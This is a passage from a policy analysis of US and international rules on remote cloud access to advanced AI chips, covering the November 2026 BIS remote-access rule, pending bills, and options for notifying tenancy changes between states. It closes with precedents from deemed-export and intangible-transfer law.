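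The risk tests also support different kinds of rules. The "could pose" test allows rules that collect information about leases before anything goes wrong. "Has demonstrated" suggests that the Commerce Secretary must first show that a use, such as training a model that makes biological weapons easier to build, has caused serious risk. That test would be poorly suited to routine notices, since most would describe harmless rentals.

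The House definition also covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", although it leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged. A provider that could face a civil penalty for negligence would have good reason to check its customers, but neither text directly requires it to identify or declare a tenant. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bills, argues in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that closing the gap requires KYC controls at cloud providers. BIS would have to create those controls by regulation.

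In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced another proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports might help with an obvious case, but they could not produce a count of foreign rentals, and the providers with the most Chinese business would have the least reason to file them.

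The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee after the January vote, and neither version had become law by early December 2026. Lawler also offered the House text as an amendment to a larger bill, apparently the annual defense bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill on chip sales to China, was a more likely route by then. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, got it included in the Senate's defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

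On December 3, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for the final defense package, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. Faisal reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the AI Overwatch Act now included language, backed by McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, so it was unclear which definition of remote access they had chosen. BIS had already acted through its November rule.

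## The US remote access rule of November 2026

Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a US license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center that will rent a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau, or the other D:5 countries. A data center can also need a license for chips it already has if it starts renting them to such a company. BIS did this by regulating the chips and left the rental contract itself outside export law.

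The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, and BIS may still revise the rule. It refers to "super intelligence" chips where earlier rules referred to AI chips, because an executive order changed the term.

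### When a supplier needs a license

The main clause is a new section of the EAR, 15 CFR 744.24. A company needs a license if all of the following are true:

- It exports advanced chips, reexports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
- It has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that serves companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.
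- The data center will give those companies direct or indirect access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s.

The clause covers AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster. It also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers. The EAR normally exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but that exemption does not apply to these servers. A separate provision, which BIS kept, extends the EAR to advanced chips made abroad with US technology, so Nvidia chips made in Taiwan are covered too.

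BIS will consider applications case by case. That is more favorable to applicants than a presumption of denial, but it gives an operator little idea of whether BIS would approve a lease to ByteDance.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of linked ones. Otherwise, an operator could split a large cluster among several buildings and keep each below the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

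An operator might still stay below the threshold by keeping its sites separate, and Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves D:5 customers. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Splitting chips up this way would hamper a large training run, which needs fast links between chips, but would matter much less for answering users' questions.

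The rule is less clear on whether BIS adds different customers together. Its explanation refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in others. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, only the second reading would require a license.

As in the 2009 opinion, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, and BIS can infer this awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The test is what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. A chip seller that honestly expects a Malaysian buyer to serve local universities does not break the rule if the buyer takes on a Chinese tenant two years later.

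To keep operators from not asking who their customers are, BIS also requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on them, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from a D:5 country or Macau. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes this as a duty on overseas data centers to identify their end users. It seems that BIS itself will learn the names of those users only when somebody applies for a license.

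**Indirect access.** An operator cannot avoid the rule just by dealing with a middleman. In the Malaysian example, the clause applies if the operator knows that a Chinese company's subsidiary is behind the Singapore reseller. If the reseller hides the subsidiary's ownership well, the operator may not know.

### How a new tenant can trigger the rule

The change-of-use clause is the part of the rule most relevant to tenancy changes. It requires a license if a data center starts providing more than the threshold amount to D:5 or Macau companies after the chips have arrived. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company that now holds the chips took no part in the original sale.

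The rule's legal basis is the EAR term "transfer (in-country)", which means a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. An item can therefore be "transferred" without moving. BIS now treats the start of large-scale service to a Chinese company as such a change.

The cases below apply the clause to the 2,000 H100s in Malaysia. They assume that everyone involved knows who the customers are and that no exemption applies.

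| Event | License needed under 744.24? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian university leases all 2,000 | No | The customer is not from a D:5 country or Macau |
| The Chinese company's subsidiary then leases all 2,000 | Yes | The lease is well above the threshold |
| The subsidiary leases only 500 | No, if it is the only such customer | 500 is below about 760 |
| The subsidiary leases 500 while another Chinese company has 400 | Probably | The total is above the threshold, if BIS adds customers together |
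| A Chinese company buys a Malaysian tenant that has all 2,000 | Probably | The tenant's ultimate parent is now in China |
| The subsidiary leases 2,000 H100s in Virginia instead | Apparently not | There is no export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country |

The purchase of a tenant could leave an operator needing a license even though the operator had done nothing. Operators would therefore have to track changes in their customers' ownership throughout each lease.

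The duty to apply falls on the data center's owner, its operator or another party making the transfer. The rule's explanation does not rank them, so in the Malaysian example, the Japanese owner, the operator and the reseller could each assume that one of the others will apply.

### Why BIS regulated the chip

BIS based the rule on the chip instead of declaring that renting out computing power is an export. Such a declaration would have contradicted its 2009 position and strained the wording of the Export Control Reform Act. The Wiley alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule materially narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

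This approach also lets BIS claim jurisdiction over companies with no other connection to the United States. A Malaysian operator with no American staff, customers or bank still holds goods subject to US law if it runs H100s.

The rule does not seem to cover rentals inside the United States. It refers to data centers "wherever located", but it requires a license only for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. A Chinese company's rental of chips in Virginia involves none of these. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would require American providers to identify such customers, but it has not taken effect. The rule could therefore push some Chinese demand toward American data centers, unless their operators refuse these customers.

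### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exemption will probably be hard to apply because it depends on what the customer does with the chips. ByteDance runs a recommender system and also trains large language models, and the same B200s can do both jobs. An operator that relied on the exemption would need to tell the two workloads apart without looking at the customer's code. A written assurance from ByteDance might protect the operator if it had no reason for doubt, but it would not stop ByteDance from changing the workload the next day.

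### Ninety days for existing rentals

Data centers that were already providing more than the threshold amount to D:5 or Macau companies before the rule came out have 90 days from its effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. They must have the license by then, so an operator that applies early could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow.

An operator that misses the deadline and keeps serving these customers will "face future export restrictions". The threat is to restrict later chip shipments, which suggests that BIS considered withholding supply its strongest leverage over rentals that had begun lawfully.

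Short leases may avoid the license requirement. A 90-day lease that began the day before the rule was published will end before the deadline, and the tenant can copy out its trained model without anyone having applied for a license.

### The license duty for five countries

The second part of the rule depends on where the chips go, whoever the tenant is. Companies now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose the five because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning chips may end up with users who are not allowed to have them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

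If the Japanese company wanted to send another 100 H100s to its Malaysian site for local hospitals, it would need a license under this part of the rule, even with no Chinese customers. Norway is not on the list, so the rule would affect a similar shipment there only if the data center served enough D:5 or Macau customers.

Chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the five-country requirement. The exemption requires a monthly report, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster says the company that exports, reexports or transfers the chips must make the report.

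The exemption favors American cloud companies over their local competitors. Oracle can bring chips into Johor without a destination license, while a Malaysian company building there needs one. But section 744.24 still applies to Oracle, so it would need a license to provide more than the threshold amount to Tencent or ByteDance.

BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system. Foreign companies involved in the evasion could go on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist.

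### Does BIS have the authority?

The main argument against the rule's legal basis comes from Congress's actions. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), written before the rule, explained that many people saw a gap in BIS's powers over remote access, which helped the Act pass the House. Tang reported that its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told Congress that physical export controls do not apply to remote access. A company fighting a penalty could cite that statement and ask why Congress needed a bill if BIS already had the power.

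BIS answers that the rule is a "logical extension of existing controls". The October 2023 controls already depended on where the buyer's ultimate parent was, and export rules have long depended on what the buyer will do with the goods.

I find this convincing for new shipments. If BIS can refuse to let a chip go to a weapons laboratory, it can probably refuse to let one go to a data center that will serve the laboratory. The argument is weaker for chips already abroad. Their owner, operator and location stay the same, and the only change is that another customer has logged in. To call that a transfer, BIS has to argue either that the operator uses the chip by providing the service or that the tenant is a user of the chip. Its earlier opinions make the second argument harder. If Congress passes the remote access language in the defense bill, much of this dispute could become moot.

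The rule has also drawn complaints about procedure. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual notice and comment period (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS also stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The staff who must interpret the rule's vaguer terms may not have chosen them, though this doesn't make the rule invalid, since BIS issued it.

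### Were earlier rentals legal?

Morrison Foerster objects that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. The Wiley alert takes the usual view that export controls had not barred Chinese companies from renting compute this way.

The government's position has some support. BIS's May 2025 statement had already warned suppliers about some training for companies headquartered in D:5 countries, and the new rule describes the old license duty as covering chips exported "for" such companies. Read broadly, that could include chips a provider bought specifically to serve one Chinese tenant. But BIS had left the public with a much narrower understanding for years, and penalizing ordinary commercial rentals on this basis would be unfair.

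The uncertainty could discourage operators from applying. An operator that seeks a license by February has to tell BIS about its existing Chinese customers, and it may worry that BIS will use the application as evidence against it. BIS could remove much of that worry by promising not to penalize rentals disclosed by the deadline.

### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS's recent record gives reason for doubt. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) described the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to show that it was cracking down, after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling and failed to limit access through overseas data centers. In the 18 months between giving up the Diffusion Rule and replacing it, the department allowed billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips to reach data centers that Chinese AI companies used.

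Violations will also be difficult to detect. Counting chips does not reveal an unlicensed lease, so BIS needs customer records held in Malaysia and Singapore, or a tip from someone who has seen them.

The best reply is that BIS does not have to catch most violations if operators are afraid enough of losing their chip supply. A cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips has a lot to lose. Large Chinese companies began moving their Nvidia budgets to domestic chips within weeks, an early sign consistent with this. The threat is much weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it wants, or one set up to serve a single Chinese customer and then close.

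### Reactions in Singapore and China

Within a day, two Singapore ministries announced that they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and discussing "trusted access" for Singapore companies with US officials, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The ministries insisted that the country has a strong rule of law, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026).

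The Singapore ministries said they do not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, but they promised action only against those that break Singapore's own laws. If a Singapore reseller violates only the US rule, its government may disapprove but take no action.

Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data center boom. This claim seems too strong for American operators, which can still get the chips more easily, but it is plausible for local companies that were counting on Chinese tenants.

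China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on the day President Trump was due to meet President Xi in Shenzhen. Reuters noted that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings, so the rule may also be leverage. BIS does not appear to have amended the rule by early December.

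### What an international notice could copy

The change-of-use clause is the most useful model for a notice between states. The notice could use the same trigger, so that an operator would have to report when a foreign customer's access rises above a set amount, even if the hardware has not moved. The provisions on indirect access, ultimate parents and linked data centers would also carry over. A grace period for existing leases would too, preferably one short enough that a 90-day lease could not end before the grace period does.

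Other parts of the rule would need changes. Many governments wouldn't accept a list of countries under a US arms embargo, and a duty to report all large foreign tenants would avoid the need to agree on a list. States could drop the recommender exemption, because a notice is much less of a burden on an operator than a license and wouldn't require the operator to find out what the customer is running. States should also name one party that has to file, and they would need to replace the knowledge test with a duty to ask.

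The rule's reach depends on American control of the chip supply, which other states can't copy. Malaysia has no comparable claim over an H100 in Norway and can't threaten to withhold the next generation of chips. But it can pass a law that binds every operator on its own territory, and Singapore can do the same for its resellers. An agreement built on such laws would treat Oracle and a Malaysian cloud company alike. It would also work for a data center full of Huawei chips, whose operator has little reason to fear losing its supply from Nvidia.

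## Deciding whether a rental should be notified at all

A government worried about foreign rentals of AI chips can forbid them, decide case by case which to allow, or only require notification. Debates about cloud access often treat these options as the same, although many arguments against a ban do not apply to a notification requirement.

### Ban, license and notice

Under a ban, the Malaysian operator has to turn the Chinese company's subsidiary away. Under a licensing system, somebody has to apply, and the lease cannot lawfully start until a government approves it. Under a duty to notify, the operator reports the lease and goes ahead with it.

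| | Ban | License | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator does | Refuses the customer | Applies and waits | Sends a report |
| If the government never responds | The lease stays illegal | The lease cannot start | The lease goes ahead |
| US example | A House bill of July 2023 | The rule of November 2026 | The training reports proposed in January 2024 |

The House bill would have prohibited support for the remote use of controlled chips by actors in China or Macau, according to Egan and Heim. The November rule is mostly a licensing system, but it lets some companies with American headquarters report instead of getting a license, as Morrison Foerster notes.

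A reporting duty can also turn into a power to stop the rental. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, point out that the January 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Department make a provider close the account of a foreign customer that it considered a cyber threat. If an operator must file a notice 30 days ahead and the government can object, the requirement is close to a license. Under notice alone, the operator reports to its own government, which passes some of the information to other governments, and none of them gains a new power to stop the rental.

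### Is a rental as good as a transfer?

The best reason to treat a rental like a sale is that the customer can end up with the same product. Governments restrict chips because of what people can do with them, above all train capable models. A company that trains a model on 2,000 rented H100s can get the same weights as if it owned the chips, and it keeps the weights when the lease ends. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that supporters of cloud controls therefore find it inconsistent to restrict the chip but not remote use of it. Renting may even suit the customer better, because they don't have to house, power or smuggle the chips.

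A short lease provides much less computing than a sale. Companies replace chips every three to four years, according to *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), an article from the American think tank RAND. On that basis, a 90-day lease provides 6% to 8% of the computing that a buyer would get. But Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, which is longer than most companies keep a chip. Those customers don't possess the chips, but they get nearly everything else a buyer would.

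Possessing the hardware still matters for some purposes. Tan gives autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as examples, but considers cloud access more than sufficient for training frontier models and for intelligence analysis.

Tan also doubts that individual rentals are large enough to matter. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tan says this is orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model. That seems overstated. Heim and Egan (2023) calculated in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 48,000 H100s for 60 days. If one Blackwell chip equals 2.5 H100s, a cluster about eight times the size of INF Tech's could complete that run in the same time. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would be about 16 times the size of INF Tech's.

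### What cutting off access can still do

Heim and Egan made that calculation in a comment to BIS, where they argued for keeping most rentals legal. They gave the same reason as in their earlier paper, that a provider can meter a rental and cut it off, while a government loses control of a chip once it is sold.

Heim and Egan opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They wanted know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone using enough compute to train a frontier model, and a ban on renting that much to companies on the Entity List. RAND added that each rental renewal is a chance to bargain, and Just Security also recommended renting as a source of lasting leverage.

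The strength of this argument depends on when the cut-off comes. A cut-off after training has ended undoes nothing, because the tenant already has the weights. A cut-off during training may also achieve less than it seems to, because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints. A tenant that loses access on day 60 can continue from the last checkpoint if it finds other chips.

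A cut-off does more damage to a company that uses rented chips to answer its customers' questions, because the company needs them every day. A cut-off can also delay the next model, which is presumably why Moonshot expects longer gaps between releases without foreign compute. A government that can revoke access therefore has some power over a tenant's future work but none over models the tenant has already copied out.

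It can use that power only if it learns of the lease in time. Egan and Heim argued that a government needs greater visibility to act effectively, whether it chooses a ban or more targeted controls.

Another limit, according to Tan, is that Washington can use this leverage only once. Cutting off Chinese companies gives them more reason to build their own supply, which weakens the threat afterwards. The November rule has probably used up much of that leverage already.

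US policy has not followed RAND's advice to rent rather than sell. In the same week of January 2026, BIS reopened a route for selling H200s to China and the House voted to let BIS restrict rentals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that these moves gave conflicting indications of what the United States was trying to achieve.

### Have the opponents of controls changed their minds?

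CSET, the Georgetown research center, was more skeptical of controls than Heim and Egan. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) advised against controlling Chinese entities' access to cloud computing because it did not appear feasible. In comments to BIS, CSET (2024) again advised against controls on American providers serving Chinese entities, for three reasons:

- The October 2023 controls had already dealt with the most worrying route, Chinese-owned data centers abroad.
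- Few Chinese entities seemed to be renting controlled chips from American providers.
- Controls would send business to foreign providers, give Chinese chipmakers more customers and cost the United States its view of Chinese AI development.

The second reason is weaker now, at least if providers from other countries are counted too. Tan mentions at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, and Tencent's deal with a Japanese provider alone covers 15,000 B200s. CSET had warned that demand could grow if the chips available outside China pulled further ahead of those inside. It also thought Chinese rules on sending data abroad might deter companies, but they don't seem to have stopped Alibaba or ByteDance from training models in Southeast Asia.

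It is unclear whether CSET's analysts would give the same advice today. Heim and Egan do not appear to have withdrawn their argument, and RAND was still making much the same case in August 2025.

Opinion has shifted more visibly at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that also posted CSET's 2023 advice on its website. In *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2026, CNAS visiting fellow Michelle Nie called for the United States to close off Chinese remote access and require cloud providers to report who their customers are. Nie did not write the 2023 advice, so her article is a change in the debate rather than a retraction.

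### Where restricted tenants would go

Controls achieve little if tenants can rent similar chips from a provider the controls do not cover. In 2024, CSET gave the example of Yotta, an Indian cloud company that had ordered 16,000 H100s and planned to order another 16,000. A rule for American providers alone would have sent Chinese customers to companies like Yotta. The November rule is harder to avoid because it applies to American chips, whatever the provider's nationality.

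Tenants could still rent inside the United States, which the rule doesn't seem to cover, though Tan suspects that Chinese companies have preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. Tenants could also turn to Chinese chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) expected Chinese companies to build data centers overseas with them. Tan warns that the cost of vetting customers may push foreign operators toward Chinese chips too, but adds that Chinese suppliers are severely short of AI chips to export.

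Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have moved some of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips since November, so displacement has begun, but they were reacting to the prospect of losing access. A notice would reduce tenants' secrecy but leave them their chips, so most would have little reason to move to slower hardware. The few that left anyway would probably include those with the most to hide, and the remaining notices would make foreign rentals look more harmless than they are.

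How many renters could leave depends on which states take part. Heim and Egan suggested starting with countries that have a lot of data center capacity, such as the UK, the EU countries, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Japan and South Korea. Their examples leave out Malaysia, Indonesia and Norway, which host many of the best-known Chinese rentals. An agreement without those three would miss much of the activity it is meant to count.

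### The case for notice alone

Some of the strongest opponents of controls liked the idea of reporting. CSET wrote that if providers had to report how much Chinese customers used controlled chips, US officials could better measure China's AI research and commercial adoption. Heim and Egan proposed that American providers tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region. The reports would include rentals too small for KYC checks, because a sudden rise could mean someone was splitting up a large job.

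Under both proposals, reports would go to a single government. Allison and Triolo's scheme is closer to notification between states. AI developers would report large training runs to their own governments, which would exchange selected details under agreed criteria. Cloud companies would confirm that notification had taken place, but would not routinely send foreign customers' details to the US government.

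This scheme would work poorly for the Malaysian lease. The subsidiary or its parent would do the reporting, possibly to Beijing, which might not be part of the agreement. Allison and Triolo acknowledge that governments would have to work out how to treat such companies. Giving the Malaysian operator the first duty to report would be safer, since it has the usage records and falls under Malaysian law. Malaysia would then tell Japan and its other partners that a new foreign customer was renting 2,000 H100s.

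The partners could ask about the lease before day 90, or compare the notice with what the Japanese owner and the Singapore reseller had reported. Over a year, the notices would give a better count of foreign rentals than anyone can now compile from news reports. Requiring them would not depend on first agreeing which tenants were dangerous. If the tenant turned out to be a film studio, the notice would have caused some needless paperwork, which is a smaller harm than wrongly denying the studio its chips.

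### Secrecy, privacy and sovereignty

**Commercial secrecy.** A rival can use the size and start date of a booking to estimate when a new model will appear. According to Allison and Triolo, a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American reporting plans raised trade-secret concerns and could reinforce US dominance. Those plans covered the model itself and the customer's history of security breaches, while a notice of a tenancy change needs only the tenant, the quantity and the dates. The quantity and dates are still sensitive, so governments would have to limit who sees them and how exact they are.

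**Customer privacy.** Nie answers the charge of surveillance by comparing cloud providers with banks, which have to identify their customers and flag suspicious activity without giving the government a view of everyone's finances. The comparison holds for the content of customers' work, since a count of chip-hours reveals neither code nor data. It is weaker on who receives the information, because a notice between states could give a customer's name to a foreign government. But at this scale nearly all customers are companies, and the personal details would mostly be the names of owners and managers.

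**Sovereignty.** The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, made it easier for American courts to get data held on servers abroad and caused a political backlash in France. Allison and Triolo feared a similar reaction if the US government collected reports on other countries' AI companies. Tan expects Southeast Asian governments to resent American rules for data centers in their countries. These objections are much weaker if Malaysia passes the reporting law itself, receives the reports and decides what to share. In return, the United States would have to report foreign tenants in places like Virginia. It is not ready to do so, because the Commerce Department has never completed the rule that would require providers to identify those tenants.

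### The burden on small users

KYC rules can be very expensive. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial companies in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion on compliance in 2022. But those rules affect every bank customer and every transaction over $10,000, while few customers rent thousands of accelerators.

A 10²⁶-operation training run would cost about $350 million at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed. A threshold at that level would exempt small users, but it would also exempt the Malaysian lease, which would cost $21.6 million at the same price. A university group that rented eight chips for a month would pay about $29,000. A threshold anywhere between $29,000 and $21.6 million would therefore require notification for the lease but not for the university group's rental.

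Most of an operator's extra work would be checking who owns each large customer, which would be hardest for small providers that have no compliance staff.

### Notices as target lists

Tenants and host states have good reason to fear that a notice would lead to sanctions. If Malaysia told Washington which Chinese companies were renting there, BIS could put them or their operators on the Entity List. A promise not to use the notices this way would be hard to enforce, because officials would still know the names and could say they had learned them elsewhere.

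A better protection is to report totals without naming tenants. Malaysia, for example, could report that tenants with Chinese parent companies held 2,000 accelerators in a given quarter, much like the regional totals that Heim and Egan proposed. Its partners could then follow the trend but could not ask about a particular lease. States that trust one another could exchange names and give everyone else totals.

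### Would states report tenants they want to protect?

Many governments would be tempted to leave some tenants out of their notifications. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand have attracted more than $21 billion of AI infrastructure investment from large American cloud companies, according to Tan, and host countries do not want to scare customers away. They may also fear Beijing, which restricted rare earth exports after the United States widened its export controls in 2025. The United States might not want to draw attention to a tenant it was watching, since its intelligence agencies can lawfully collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad.

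Overlapping reporting duties would make omissions easier to spot. If Japan required reports from chip owners and Singapore required them from resellers, both would notice if Malaysia did not report the lease. ByteDance's rental in Norway would also involve three states, since the operator is British and the tenant is a Singapore company. The cross-check fails if the owner, operator and reseller are all in one country, or if every government involved wants the business. A tenant that wanted to hide would look for such an arrangement.

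A government that has promised to report rentals also takes a risk when it omits a tenant from its reports. A share offering or a public tender can expose the rental later, as happened with Nscale and Shenzhen University, and its partners would then know it had broken the agreement. The risk of exposure is only a modest deterrent, but a duty to report large rentals is a small burden and would be worth having even if some states cheated. Governments that now require licenses would be unwise to replace them with notices.

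## What the law on intangible technology transfer offers as a precedent

Export law already covers some transfers in which no goods cross a border. If an American company shows controlled engineering drawings to a Chinese employee in California, US law can treat that as an export to China. The European Union has rules on technology that people send by email or pass on through training. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that sets common standards for export controls, also has guidance on such transfers.

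The rules on intangible technology transfer are a good precedent for basing a duty on who receives something rather than where it goes. They are a weaker precedent for controlling what a cloud tenant receives, because they cover knowledge, and a tenant rents the use of a machine.

### How the US deemed-export rule works

Suppose a company in California wants an engineer to work with controlled drawings. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the company has to answer four questions:

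1. **Do the EAR cover the information?** They leave out published information, the results of fundamental research and the content of ordinary university courses. They cover other controlled technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. They also cover source code, the human-readable form of a program, but giving somebody in the United States the compiled program is not a deemed export.
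2. **Would the company "release" it?** A release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology or source code, or receives it in a spoken or written exchange. An engineer who walks past a closed cabinet has received nothing. Using a password to open a controlled file for somebody can be a release.
3. **Which country does the engineer count as coming from?** The EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens, US permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, are exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*.
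4. **Would sending the same technology to that country require a license?** If so, the company generally needs one before the release.

The rule also applies abroad. If a Norwegian company shows controlled American technology to a Chinese employee in Oslo, the EAR can treat that as a "deemed reexport" to China, with exceptions for some regular employees. US law therefore already covered disclosures of technology in foreign offices years before the November rule on rentals in foreign data centers.

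The State Department runs a separate set of rules for military items, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Under *Export* in the Code of Federal Regulations, releasing technical data to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export. But the ITAR consider every citizenship the person holds or has ever held, plus any current permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. A release to an engineer who grew up as a Chinese citizen and later became Canadian is therefore an export to both China and Canada under the ITAR, but only to Canada under the EAR.

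The EAR test is easier for an employer to apply because it needs only a person's latest citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR test is more cautious but also requires past citizenships. Neither test would work unchanged for companies, because a company can reincorporate in another country much more easily than a person can change citizenship.

### Why encrypted data is exempt

Since a release depends on what somebody can read, the EAR make an exception for data that nobody on the way can read. A company can send or store controlled technology or software abroad without exporting it if the data meets four conditions:

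- It is unclassified.
- It has end-to-end encryption, so it stays unreadable between sender and recipient and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as effective.
- The company does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country.

The sender and the recipient can be the same company. An American chip designer could therefore keep encrypted drawings on a server in Malaysia without a license, even though the Malaysian operator holds the files. The State Department (2019) added a similar exclusion to the ITAR in an interim rule.

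The exclusion for encrypted data supports the idea that access matters more than location, but a reporting duty for AI compute should not copy it. Encryption prevents a thief from reading a stolen drawing, but it doesn't change how many chip-hours a tenant uses.

### EU rules on electronic transfers and technical help

In the EU, exporting includes sending controlled software or technology electronically outside the bloc, or making it available online to people there. Regulation 2021/821, the current law on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, kept this approach from the 2009 regulation it replaced. Exporters need authorization beforehand and must keep records, which national authorities can inspect.

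The EU has no general equivalent of the US deemed-export rule. *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018) explained that the 2009 regulation was part of EU trade policy and could not regulate the movement of people. A company needed a license to email controlled data from its Paris office to its Singapore office, but teaching the same material to a foreign student in Paris did not require one unless French law added a requirement.

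Regulation 2021/821 narrowed that gap by adding rules on technical assistance, such as repairs, training and advice. They cover help for a resident of a non-EU country who is temporarily in the EU. The helper needs authorization if a national authority has warned that the items involved may be for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. A helper who already knows of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require authorization.

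This is a useful model because it starts with a notice and requires a license only when the government sees a reason for one. But it has the same weakness as the US knowledge tests, because the duty to notify depends on what the helper knows.

EU lawmakers also struggled with cloud storage. In 2016, the European Commission proposed controlling electronic transfers only when they made technology available to people outside the EU, partly to make cloud services easier to use. According to Bromley and Maletta, the industry group Digital Europe objected that a company supplying the technology behind a cloud service might become responsible for whoever downloaded files from it. Operators could make the same objection to having to report a reseller's customers, so the law would need to state whose customers each company must identify.

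### What the Wassenaar guidance recommends

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006) recommends that governments define what counts as an intangible export and when it happens. It also recommends that companies, universities and individuals record the technology, the dates and the end user for licensed transfers. Its enforcement recommendations are that governments check compliance regularly, train investigators, monitor suspected violators and penalize violations.

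Those records are close to what a notice of a tenancy change would need, except that the notice would state a quantity of compute instead of the technology. However, the guidance calls only for companies to keep the records and show them to their own government on request. Governments may also voluntarily tell one another about suspicious attempts to get controlled technology, but a routine lease would not prompt such an exchange.

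The Wassenaar guidance is not binding, although the EU regulation makes other Wassenaar standards directly applicable law in member states, as SIPRI (2026) notes. Japan and Norway take part in Wassenaar, but Malaysia, Singapore and China do not. Using Wassenaar as the forum for notices would leave out two of the three governments in the Malaysian example.

| Rules | Who has to act | When | Compliance checks |
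|---|---|---|---|
| EAR deemed exports | The company or university releasing the technology | License before release | Partly the company's own controls |
| ITAR deemed exports | The company or university releasing the technical data | Approval before release | Records that the State Department can inspect |
| EU electronic transfers | The exporter | Authorization before sending the technology or making it available | Records and national inspections |
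| EU technical assistance | The person or company giving the help | Notice or authorization beforehand, if there is a link to certain weapons or military uses | National authorities |
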